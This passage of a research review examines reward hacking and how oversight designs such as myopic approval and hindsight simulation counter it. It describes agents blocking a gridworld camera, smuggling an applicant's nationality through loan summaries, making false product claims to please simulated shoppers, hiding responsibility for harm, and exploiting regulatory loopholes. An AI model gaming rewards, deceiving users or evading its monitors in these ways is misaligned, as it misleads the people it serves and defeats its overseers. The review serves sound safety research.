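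The team added random errors to the approvals to imitate a poorer forecaster, and the one-step agent then did the intended task less reliably. They could compensate by lengthening the optimization horizon, which is the number of steps over which training adds up rewards. A longer horizon let the agent learn more from the game itself, but beyond some length the agent learned to block the camera. Even with large errors, the team found a horizon that gave strong performance without hacking.

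Choosing a safe horizon is easier in a gridworld than in a hospital, because the experimenters can see when the agent cheats. In a version with four partly see-through boxes instead of two solid ones, they could set whether blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes. The horizon could safely be longer when the hack needed more boxes. A developer who doesn't know how many steps the easiest hack takes has to guess, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend guessing low.

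Bad forecasts can also be worse than none. An agent trained without approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than one trained with very noisy approval. Presumably some of the random errors favoured positions from which the hack was easy.

A shorter horizon also doesn't always mean a lower reward. The paper includes a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91 because the path that looks best over two steps ends badly. Longer horizons therefore tend to bring more reward and more hacking, as they did in the gridworld, but this isn't guaranteed.

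These results came from an exact calculation that is possible only in tiny worlds. The team repeated the main comparison with a neural network trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and got the same result averaged over ten trials. They also began MONA training with a network that always blocked the camera. The network unlearned this hack in about as many steps as a fresh network took to learn the task. So MONA can remove a hack as well as prevent one, at least where the approval is exact.

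A fourth task gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but always went back to normal bidding, so there was no stable hack for MONA to prevent.

### When the approval comes from a simulated result

Farquhar and colleagues also used the loan task to test their rule about approval. This time they scored each summary with a rollout, which runs the task forward to see what follows. A frozen language model read the summary and decided the loan, and the score of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still trained one step at a time, so its own later decision did not affect how it learned to write summaries.

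The hacking came back. The agent quickly learned to write summaries that carried the forbidden information, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality, even though nobody had told it to use nationality. This didn't happen when another language model rated the summaries and nobody ran the task to see the outcome. Both cases used the same task and the same short-sighted training, so the difference came from how approval was given.

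Freezing the second model didn't stop the writer from passing secrets to it. The frozen model already reacted in its own way to differences between summaries, so the writer only had to try many summaries and find out which ones led to the rewarded decision. Freezing would have worked if passing on a secret required a code that both models had to learn, because a frozen model can't learn.

Suppose the frozen model makes the rewarded decision 60% of the time when it reads neutral summaries and 80% of the time when the summaries include nationality. A neutral summary then earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and a summary with nationality earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The agent gets the extra 0.4 immediately, as approval for the summary, so even an agent that ignores later rewards learns to pass on the nationality. With the rollout, the hack needs only one rewarded step instead of two. Theorem 3.1 doesn't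 help, because the consequences it puts out of the agent's reach are now part of the approval.

Another measurement supports this explanation. The team gave a frozen model the summaries agents had written in the main experiment and compared its score with the agent's own. Early in ordinary training the two scores were close, so the agent's first hack worked on a reader that had never trained with it. The gap widened later, as the agent learned to write summaries it could read better than the frozen model could. Freezing the reader would have prevented only this later improvement.

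A rollout differs slightly from a forecast because somebody runs the frozen model and scores its decision. Developers could instead train an outcome predictor to estimate that score from the application and the summary. A perfectly accurate predictor would give each summary the same approval, on average, as the rollout. Training would then push the agent in the same direction, even though nobody had observed the results of its actions. A cruder predictor that missed the hidden information wouldn't reward it, so in this case improving the predictor would bring back more of the hack.

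This happens because the score rewards the use of nationality. If the approval had compared each decision with what the applicant's income and expenses justified, a summary that stated both figures clearly would have been enough, and the agent would have gained little by passing on nationality. This explanation fits the earlier experiment by Uesato and colleagues, in which a forecaster trained on true rewards gave a planner little reason to tamper, and the gridworld, where exact forecasts of the right outcome did no harm. In the rollout experiment, the agent optimized against an accurate estimate of a bad score, as the clinic planner does with the recorded wait.

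The experiment used one small model on one two-step task, with data that made the forbidden information decisive. It therefore shows that short-sighted training can fail when the approval comes from simulated outcomes, but not how often it would fail in other settings.

### Six ways to build the approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six designs that differ in how much approval depends on outcomes, listed in what they expect to be roughly decreasing order of safety. The table applies each design to the clinic planner's request for permission to edit the database, assuming that the overseer is an honest manager and that any outside forecast or measured result concerns the recorded wait.

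| How the manager decides what to approve | Approval for the request | Did the team test it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She forecasts how she would finish the job herself | Low: she would only correct typing errors | The gridworld approval was close to this |
| 2. She forecasts how useful the step is if the planner carries on | Low, unless she expects the purge and likes it | Yes, according to the paper, in the main experiments |
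| 3. She asks a stronger predictor, such as a market or a research team | High, if it foresees the purge | No |
| 4. She finishes the job herself in a simulator, or in reality | Low, unless the planner nudges her into purging the list | Yes, with a frozen model in her place; hacking returned |
| 5. She lets the planner finish the job in a simulator | High, if the simulator includes the database | No |
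| 6. She lets the planner finish in reality and measures the result | High | In effect, as ordinary training |

If the manager has to picture finishing the job herself, the planner can't get credit for anything she couldn't carry out. This is very restrictive, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have made. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect the second design to be the right choice in many cases, and they classify their main experiments under it. That classification seems generous for the two language-model tasks, because neither involved really forecasting how useful a step would be. The judge in the coding task checked whether tests were correct, and the monitor in the loan task looked for mentions of nationality.

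The team didn't test an overseer that asks a stronger predictor, although this design is the closest to the outcome predictors that developers are likely to train. They do describe how it could fail. Suppose the overseer in the loan task runs a prediction market on the agent's score. Traders notice that a summary conveys the applicant's nationality, so they expect a high score and bid up the price. The overseer sees the price and approves the summary without knowing why the traders expected it to score well. The overseer has followed MONA's rule, because nobody has observed an outcome, but has still rewarded the hack.

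Elsewhere the paper lists prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval. Both statements can be true, depending on what the traders bet on and what they tell the overseer. Traders who bet on the real wait have no reason to favour a purge. If they bet on the recorded wait but have to explain their bids, the manager can at least object. If she receives only a price, she has handed the decision to traders who will correctly predict the recorded wait instead of the real one.

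A subtler problem arises when the honest manager finishes the job in a simulator. She wouldn't knowingly purge the list, but the planner could send its request with a list of "duplicate entries" that are really patients. If she deletes them, the simulated record improves and the planner earns approval for misleading her. The frozen model in the loan experiment similarly helped complete a hack it wasn't trying to carry out.

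When the planner finishes the job in a simulator, the incentives are close to those of ordinary training. The one remaining advantage is that the planner can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. If the simulator covers clinics and patients but has no database, the purge would earn no reward. Other researchers want evaluators to see simulated results so that a plausible description is less likely to fool them.

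The order of the list probably depends on the predictor. For the database request, a forecaster that accurately predicts the recorded wait gives higher approval than an honest manager working in a simulator, even though the list puts the forecaster on the safer side. Farquhar and colleagues left it to later work to test in realistic settings which designs best balance safety with useful new ideas.

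### Approval from a trained classifier

Heath (2026), an independent researcher, began that work in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* by replacing the gridworld's exact approvals with learned ones, using code the DeepMind team had released. In the released results, which serve as the baseline, the ordinary PPO agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. The MONA agent with exact approval never hacked and did the intended task in 99.9% of cases.

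For the learned version, Heath recorded examples of the game and trained two simple classifiers on them. Both took the time, the position and the action as inputs. One estimated the probability that the agent would go on to behave as intended, and the other the probability that it would hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. For example, a move with a 70% chance of leading to the intended behaviour and a 20% chance of leading to the hack would receive an approval of 0.5.

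| | Hacked | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, released results | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, released results | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best new run | 0% | 11.9% |

The 0% for learned approval is weak evidence of safety, because the agent had barely learned to play. The new runs lasted from 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million for the original runs. The best run lasted 1,536 steps, which is about 31 games at the maximum length of 50 steps. Blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes is harder than pushing in one, and the agent pushed in one box as intended in only 11.9% of games. It failed in most of the other games.

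A longer run might raise the intended behaviour to 99.9%, or it might bring back the hack once the agent became skilful enough to exploit the classifiers' mistakes. Heath says that either is possible, and that the approvals may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. The fairest comparison for the 0% would be an ordinary agent trained for the same 1,536 steps, which might not have found the hack either. Most of the new settings had only one run each, so chance could explain some of the differences between them.

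Another reason for caution about the result is that one of the classifiers learned from examples of hacking, so it penalised moves that led to hacking by design. That is possible in a gridworld, where everybody knows what the hack looks like, but MONA is meant to protect an overseer who can't recognise it. A health service that could label every purged list correctly would hardly need MONA. A closer test of outcome predictors would train the classifier on the flawed score alone and run it for a million steps.

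### What MONA gives up, and what newer agents do

Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. For example, a chatbot can earn a good rating for a single reply by flattering its user. In the coding task, an agent could skip solving the problem and write a program that recognises each test input and returns a stored answer. The length penalty discouraged such programs, not the short-sighted training. The researchers argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to spot if developers keep each step small enough to judge, but nobody knows how small that is for a system far more capable than its overseers.

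They also accept that a MONA agent will earn less measured reward than an ordinary one almost by definition, because it isn't trained to maximize total reward. Where the measurement is trustworthy, that is a loss. In 2025 they thought current systems probably didn't need MONA, and they advised developers to watch for hacks and correct them instead. But they warned against training an agent on a weak monitor's verdicts, because the hacks the monitor can't detect would survive, as resistant bacteria survive a weak antibiotic.

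As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of MONA on a stronger model. But newer agents attempt longer hacks than those in these experiments. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gave coding agents very long software tasks and found that several attempts to cheat the checks took 30 to 40 steps or more. Agents made at least one such attempt on 15 of the 20 audited tasks. None of the attempts earned a reward, but they used only 5% to 45% as much text as honest work on the same task, so training on the final score could favor them if even a few succeeded.

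*SpecBench* (2026) also found that reward hacking by coding agents grows with the size of the task. The largest gap it attributed to reward hacking was 21 percentage points when the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points when it had more than 25,000. More capable models hacked less on average, but they still did it. These findings weaken the case for postponing MONA, but they don't show that MONA would work on large tasks, where an overseer might have to judge thousands of steps.

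Scoring every step can also go wrong on its own. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on a mix of final results and a judge's scores for each step. After 30 updates, the judge's scores kept rising while the results got worse. The agent had probably learned to overuse habits the judge scored highly, such as inspecting the video and reflecting on its work, until it ran out of turns. It hit the turn limit in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for an agent trained on results alone.

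This experiment didn't use MONA, whose one-step training would remove any advantage from stretching out a task to collect more approval. One-step training wouldn't help if the judge simply rated another round of reflection above finishing the video. To fix the problem, the researchers phased out the judge's scores between updates 20 and 30 and trained on results from then on. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 from training on results throughout. This fix requires a measure of results that developers trust, and MONA is meant for developers who don't have one.

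## Experiments: forecasts distorted by the planner's own words

MONA keeps measured results out of the approval, so the overseer may have to judge a step from the planner's own description of it. If that description can raise the overseer's expectations, training will reinforce the wording that raises them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *RLHS* that this can happen, and that showing evaluators a simulated result largely prevents it. They trained chatbots to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses, and compared feedback given before and after the customer learned how the advice had turned out.

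### Foresight and hindsight

Developers commonly ask people which of two replies they prefer and train chatbots to give more replies like the preferred one. When the replies give advice, people usually choose before they have acted on it. Their choice is therefore partly a forecast of how the advice will work out, and the advice itself has influenced that forecast.

Liang and colleagues define a conversation's foresight value as the benefit the customer expects after talking to the chatbot. Its hindsight value is the benefit a simulator predicts using its own information about the world. The simulator can be a language model, and developers can keep its information independent of the chatbot by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

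Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a cheap set has a 20% chance of having it. A suitable set is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0.

| What the chatbot tells the customer | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It probably isn't 8K | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| It is 8K (the customer is now 95% sure) | Buys | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |

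Training favours the false claim when it uses foresight and the honest answer when it uses hindsight. The conversation still affects the simulated result, because it determines what the customer buys, but it can't change the television itself.

For this reason, Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, since the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort the simulator's beliefs. But the chatbot can still benefit from the simulator's existing mistakes. If the simulator wrongly treats every set from one brand as having 8K, training will favour recommending that brand.

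The team also worked out how much hindsight an evaluator needs. If the evaluator sees the results of N further steps, a comparison between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

This limit is the most that the unseen later steps could be worth. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20, and about 0.05 when N is 50. The proof assumes that the evaluator sees the true rewards for the steps it is shown, but a health service looking at its own database would not see them.

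### Advice for simulated shoppers

In each shopping scenario, a customer chose among three products and needed one feature, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, though some listings omitted a feature, and the customer had to ask the chatbot for this information. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose which of two shops gave better service.

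Under immediate feedback, the simulated customer made this choice right after the conversations. Under simulated hindsight, it made the choice after deciding what to buy and learning whether the product had the required feature. The team collected 11,000 comparisons for each of the three kinds of advice, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and kept 1,200 scenarios for testing.

They then measured the customer's true utility:

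- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

If two 8K sets cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores about 0.77.

The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO generates new replies during training and scores them with a learned model of the customer's preferences. DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

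| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, since no purchase scores below −1. With simulated hindsight, both satisfaction and utility rose, although satisfaction ended well below the level the adviser had reached by making false promises. Some shops had no suitable product, so even a perfect adviser couldn't have averaged a utility of 1.

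Immediate feedback did more damage under PPO than under DPO, a statistically significant difference. The small simulator was less accurate than the large one but still brought utility above zero, which supports the argument that independence matters more than accuracy, at least in a task this simple. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern for restaurants and courses. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

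The chatbots still seem to track the facts after training. A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gave Llama-3-8B 3,600 shopping scenarios and controlled what information it had about the feature the customer wanted. When the listing didn't specify the feature, the model claimed the product had it 20.9% of the time before training on immediate feedback and 84.5% afterwards. When the listing showed that the feature was missing, the false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's beliefs, estimated from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, changed much less than its claims, so its claims had mostly stopped reflecting those beliefs.

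### Real customers and expert reviewers

A language model playing a customer might be easier to fool than a person. To check, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people. In all ten, most people preferred the same shop as the simulated customer, and the simulated customer's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the main experiment with people gave results in the same direction.

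In that experiment, 200 participants each took on one of ten shopping tasks, half with a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained on simulated hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, and they gave answers prepared in advance. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, and the team counted returns as regret.

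| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got nearly the same first ratings, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Users who gave the honest chatbot higher first ratings also tended to get better results, but the team found no significant link among users of the other chatbot. The participants weren't spending their own money and had been told what to want, so the study can't show how well people judge advice when their needs are vague.

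Training only on the shopping task also changed how Llama-3-8B behaved elsewhere. Its average accuracy on the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with simulated hindsight. On HaluEval's question-answering test, which asks a model to spot invented answers, it scored 0.57, 0.50 and 0.58 respectively. The model was also tested on how far its answers shifted to suit the user's preferences, where a lower score is better. That score went from 0.685 before training to 0.700 with immediate feedback and 0.667 with hindsight. These effects are much smaller than those in the shopping task, and the smallest may be noise.

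The shoppers depended on the chatbot for almost everything they knew, but experts judging plans in their own field can also be too hopeful. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) asked 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned research ideas, 24 from an AI system and 19 from human experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project. Other experts had rated the ideas beforehand, and a similar group rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

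Before the experiments, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the AI's ideas at 6.00 on a scale of 1 to 10. Once the experiments were done, the effectiveness rating fell to 4.13. The rating for the human ideas barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. Someone choosing by the advance ratings would have preferred the AI's ideas, but the finished human projects scored slightly higher on average, by a margin that could be due to chance. The drop in the AI's ratings shows that plausible writing can mislead experts even without training that rewards it. It isn't evidence of manipulation, because nobody had trained this AI system to impress the reviewers.

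### Results the evaluator doesn't see or doesn't punish

Hindsight removes the reward for a false claim only if the result exposes it. The simulated customers learned whether the product they bought had the required feature, but not what the other products were like. In one test conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only one suitable model, at $950, although another cost $770. The customer bought the $950 model, which scores about 0.81 for true utility, and would have had no complaint on learning that its racks were adjustable.

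Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this limited form of hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to hide prices. In other runs, when they gave the evaluator full information about the outcome, satisfaction matched utility more closely. A health service would find that harder to do, because nobody knows what every plan would have done.

An evaluator can also fail to use evidence it has. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) describes agents whose reward model received their private work logs, reasoning and final answers. The model scored responses for helpfulness and safety, but it could still give high rewards to answers that hid the agent's responsibility for its actions. The agents learned to invent facts, point to other causes or present a harmful motive as an accident.

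### When each side is right

In reply to the hindsight proposal, Farquhar and colleagues say they see the flattering chatbot as a one-step reward hack, which hindsight can address, but they think hindsight brings back multi-step hacks. Their evidence is the loan experiment, where approval based on a simulated decision taught the agent to pass along an applicant's nationality. For much more capable systems, they would keep judging actions in advance and use other methods against one-step hacks, such as AI assistance for the overseer.

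The two teams each tested their own method in a setting where the other method's main advantage didn't matter. The shopping chatbot could influence what the customer expected but not whether a television had 8K resolution. In the MONA experiments, the agent could influence the result that earned the reward, but it had little chance to win approval with false promises, because the approval came from narrow checks or the researchers' own calculations.

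Plan B, which removes patients from the waiting list, can fail in both ways. Suppose an overseer reads "clean the list" and imagines the real wait falling from 40 days to 20.

| What the overseer relies on | Score for Plan A (open clinics) | Score for Plan B (strike patients off) |
|---|---|---|
| A plain description of the plan | 10 | −5 |
| The planner's description, "clean the list" | 10 | 20 |
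| A simulation of the real wait | 10 | −5 |
| A simulation of the recorded wait | 10 | 25 |

Showing the overseer a simulation of the real wait corrects the misleading description. Showing the recorded wait makes matters worse, because even an overseer who had a plain description might drop a sound objection after seeing an impressive number. Plan B takes only one step, so hindsight can also fail on one-step hacks when it shows the wrong result.

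Developers may well simulate the wrong outcomes, because the easiest ones to simulate are those that companies already record. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a small recommendation model with rewards from a simulator of user engagement. Such a simulator can predict that people would ignore a recommendation, but not that they would regret the hour they spent on it.

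The number of simulated steps also affects the score. If the planner requests database access a month before purging the list, a one-week simulation shows no benefit from the request, while a three-month simulation shows the recorded wait falling and gives the request a high score. Under the formula for the cut-off error, a longer simulation has a smaller error because it leaves out fewer consequences, but it also gives the planner credit for the first steps of a longer hack. If the simulation tracked the real wait instead, the request would earn nothing from the purge, however long the simulation ran.

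So judging in hindsight is better when the planner can easily mislead the evaluator but can't corrupt the displayed result. If the planner can corrupt the result and the overseer can check the planner's claims, it is better to judge the plan in advance. In many real plans the planner can do both, so the overseer has to protect the forecast as well as the measurement. A developer could try training one step at a time while showing the overseer a simulation of patients' real waits, but neither team tested that combination. MONA never removed the planner's incentive to influence whoever gives the approval, and this combination wouldn't remove it either.

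### Simulators that have to read the plan

The shopping simulator could ignore the chatbot's words because a television's resolution doesn't depend on them. But an outcome predictor has to read a plan to forecast its results, so it can't ignore the words of the planner that wrote it.

An evaluator can limit the influence of a plan's wording by translating the plan into a fixed set of actions and simulating only those. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems that work this way, in fields such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two were based on real regulations with loopholes that people had found and the authorities had later closed. The researchers restored these loopholes to see whether a planner would find them too.

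The planner, an open model called Qwen3-30B-A3B, received the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan to earn as many points as possible. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. The simulator, a second model called Gemini-3-flash, matched the plan to a list of possible actions, worked out those actions' effects from written instructions, and added up the points. The planner received neither the list nor the instructions. Liu and colleagues fixed both in advance because people and models give inconsistent scores when they judge social consequences directly.

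Training then favoured the plans with the best simulated results. A plan that broke a rule earned 0. A valid plan earned 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far. Either way, it could earn up to 1 more for its rank within its batch. Whenever a loophole succeeded, the system added a rule against it, so the planner had to find another way to score. Each run lasted ten rounds of six plans.

In the 32 historical cases, the trained planner found 61.25% of the loopholes that the authorities had later closed. These were generally plans that obeyed the wording of a rule but defeated its purpose. The untrained model found 53.75% when it generated the same number of plans, so it could already find most of what the trained planner found if given enough attempts. In 20 invented rule systems set in fictional worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained planner, with 60.60% against 52.10%.

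These results support the worry that optimizing against forecasts brings back outcome optimization. The simulator scored every plan before anyone carried it out, and the planner still learned to pursue the points in ways that undermined the rules' purpose. One-step training wouldn't have helped, because each plan was already a single step.

Judging the plans without a simulator might not have helped much either. When Liu and colleagues had the planner's own model review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. A better-informed overseer might do better, but Farquhar and colleagues' hope that one-step hacks are usually easier to spot seems less likely to hold when the hack is a plan that sounds legal. Raising the penalties for bad outcomes to 20 times their original size delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the planner eventually found, presumably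 because a plan that stays within the written rules triggers few penalties.

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the historical cases. Scores mostly peaked early, but the planner kept finding loopholes. Later plans often used the same underlying trick in language that followed the newly added rules more closely. The new rules tended to ban the visible form of a loophole but not its mechanism.

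### Was the planner exploiting the rules or the simulator?

A high score in such an experiment may come from the plan exploiting either a real weakness in the rules or a mistake by the simulator, for example by using phrases that Gemini misreads as a profitable action.

Liu and colleagues checked how the simulator translated plans into actions by showing 64 plans to human annotators, two per plan. The annotators accepted the simulator's reading in 89.8% of judgements, but some plans triggered no listed action, which made them easy to read correctly. Among the 46 plans for which the simulator recorded an action, both annotators accepted the reading 73.9% of the time. A planner may therefore still be able to gain from its choice of words.

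The team also tested whether the planner's model could anticipate the simulator. They took 441 pairs of plans written for identical prompts, in which only one plan had scored points. They showed the model each pair in both orders and asked which plan the scoring system would rate higher. It picked the successful plan 66.0% of the time when that plan came first and 41.5% of the time when it came second. Its overall accuracy was 53.7%.

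Most of this pattern comes from a preference for whichever plan came first. The model chose the first plan 66.0% of the time when it was the successful one and 58.5% when it wasn't, so the plans' success shifted its choice by only 7.5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the planner was exploiting the rules, not the simulator's preferences.

The check makes it less likely that the model knew what the simulator scored highly and wrote its plans accordingly. But training doesn't require such knowledge, because it reinforces whatever scored well, as it did with the summaries in the loan experiment. The test also can't cleanly separate the two explanations, because a model that understood which plan made better use of the rules should also have been able to pick the winner.

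The match with real loopholes is stronger evidence, because authorities closed those loopholes in the real world. But the researchers knew about them when they built the historical cases, and the planner may have read about them before training. A more direct test would have legal experts score the same plans, or use a second simulator that another team built from the same regulations. If the planner had learned to exploit the rules, its later plans should also score higher than its earlier ones on this test.

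## Experiments: planners that search against a learned scorer

Besides being trained against a forecast, a planner can optimize against one while it is running, by generating many plans, scoring each one and carrying out the one that scores highest. Turner worried about planners that seek high grades, but a search can pick overrated plans even when the plans are random variations and nothing in the system aims to fool the scorer.

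In the earlier clinic example, the shortest of 10,000 forecasts for equally good plans was about 19 days too short on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are right on average.

A scorer overestimates the winning option most when the options are nearly equal in value. Suppose it scores three options, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If all three are worth the same, the winner's score is 0.85 too high on average. The overestimate falls to 0.54 if their true values are 1 apart, and to 0.07 if they are 3 apart, according to Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Planners often search among small variations of one idea, where the overestimate is close to its largest.

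Smith and Winkler's remedy is to discount the estimates using Bayesian statistics. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the discount for systems that repeatedly propose changes and keep the one with the best measured gain. Suppose the measured gains have a standard deviation of 2 points, and half of their variance is noise. Of ten changes, the one with the best measured gain will appear about 3.1 points better than the average change but will really be about 1.5 points better.

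Because of the optimizer's curse, the chosen plan tends to turn out worse than its score predicted, but it can still be better than a plan chosen without search. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out when search stops helping or does harm. If the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for every candidate, trying more candidates keeps improving the choice. If very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve, then as more candidates are tried, an extreme score eventually reflects a large error more often than a good candidate, and the choice becomes no better than a random one. If the errors are largest for bad candidates, the choice can become worse than random.

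A forecaster for the health service might well be in that last position. Its forecasts would be least reliable for drastic, untried plans. If those plans are also worse on average, they will tend to have the very best forecasts.

### The robot arm that stopped opening the drawer

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how much this kind of search harms simulated robots. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

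The planner starts from a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each step, it makes 256 random variations of what this policy would do over the next 20 steps and simulates each one. A learned scorer adds up the points for each variation. The planner then averages the 256 plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and carries out the first action of the average. In a gentle search the weights are fairly even, while in a hard search nearly all the weight goes to the plan with the best score.

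The simulation was exact, so the planner predicted the results of its actions correctly and could only be wrong about how good those results were. The scorers were small neural networks trained on pairs of clips to predict which clip a judge would prefer. Crowd workers judged 2,000 pairs for each of two walking robots, the cheetah and the hopper. For a robot arm, most labels came from a program that sometimes made mistakes. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred pairs without knowing which clip had earned more reward.

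The researchers ran the same search with the true reward as a perfect scorer, to find out how much of any loss came from the planner itself. The table shows the average true reward per run.

| Task and labels | Starting policy | Perfect scorer, hard search | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, crowd labels | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, crowd labels | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
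| Open a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Open a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Slide a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

With a scorer trained on human labels, hard search on the drawer task earned 76% less than the policy it started from. It opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, while the starting policy opened it in 10 of 10. Yet the learned scorers matched the judges on 75% to 97% of the pairs kept out of training for testing.

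In the recorded runs, the arm guided by synthetic labels moved its hand into a corner that the scorer rated highly but the training data had never covered. With human labels, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The same thing happened when the planner used a learned simulation instead of an exact one, and when the scorer judged camera images. The image scorer was right on 87% of held-out pairs, but hard search against it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

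On the hopper, planning often failed even with the perfect scorer. It earned 575 with gentle search, but in most of the harder searches the hopper fell over before the end of the run. The score covered only the next 20 steps, so a plan could score well and still lead to a fall on step 30. The health service would have the same problem if it judged plans by a perfect six-month forecast and the harm came in the second year.

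Search did help with one task, opening a window. The arm earned 295 without search and between 375 and 392 with hard search, however many labels the scorer had. Random changes to the plan did less damage there than in the other tasks, so choosing the better-scored changes more than made up for that damage.

More labels helped in some cases. With 2,000 synthetic labels, moving from gentle to hard search raised the reward on the drawer from 899 to 948, but still cut the reward on the plate from 977 to 319.

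### How far a search can be trusted

Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on how wrong a search can be about its own gain. Give every plan a weight of 1 before the search. Afterwards the plans have new weights w, which still average 1. The predicted gain is the amount by which the weighted average of the scores exceeds their plain average, and the true gain is the same figure for the plans' true values. If e is the scorer's error on a plan, meaning its score minus its true value, subtracting one gain from the other leaves

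predicted gain − true gain = average of (w − 1) × (e − average e)

A search overestimates its gain only if it favors plans that the scorer overrates more than others. An error that affects every plan equally cancels out. For example, if forecasts are 10 days too optimistic for every plan, the choice between plans doesn't change.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that an average of products can't be larger than the root mean square of one factor times that of the other. This gives the bound:

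difference between predicted and true gain ≤ error spread × distance moved

The error spread is the standard deviation of e across the plans. The distance moved is the root mean square of w − 1. It is 0 if the weights stay equal and √(N − 1) if one of the N plans gets all the weight.

Suppose there are 256 plans, their predicted scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the error spread is 0.5. A gentle search might give a weight of 1.3 to a plan that scores 1 point above average, a weight of 0.7 to a plan 1 point below, and so on in proportion. The distance this search moves and its predicted gain are both 0.3. The error in that gain is at most 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the true gain is at least 0.15.

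If the planner instead takes only the top plan, the distance is √255, or about 16, and the error can be as large as 8. The predicted gain is near 3 if the scores follow a bell curve, so the chosen plan could be about 5 points worse than the average plan.

That would take very bad luck, because almost all of the scorer's error would have to fall on the one plan the planner chose. If the errors instead follow a bell curve and are unrelated to how good the plans are, the top plan will be about 2 points better than average, which is far more than the gain from the gentle search. But a developer who knows only the spread of the errors can't tell which case applies.

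For such a developer, Bakshi and Bose derive the search that guarantees the largest gain. It discards every plan below a certain score and weights the others by how far they exceed it. In the example, it would discard roughly the lowest 60% of plans, move a distance of about 1.7 and guarantee a gain of about 0.5. If the error spread is as large as the spread of the scores, no search can guarantee a gain, so the safest choice is not to search.

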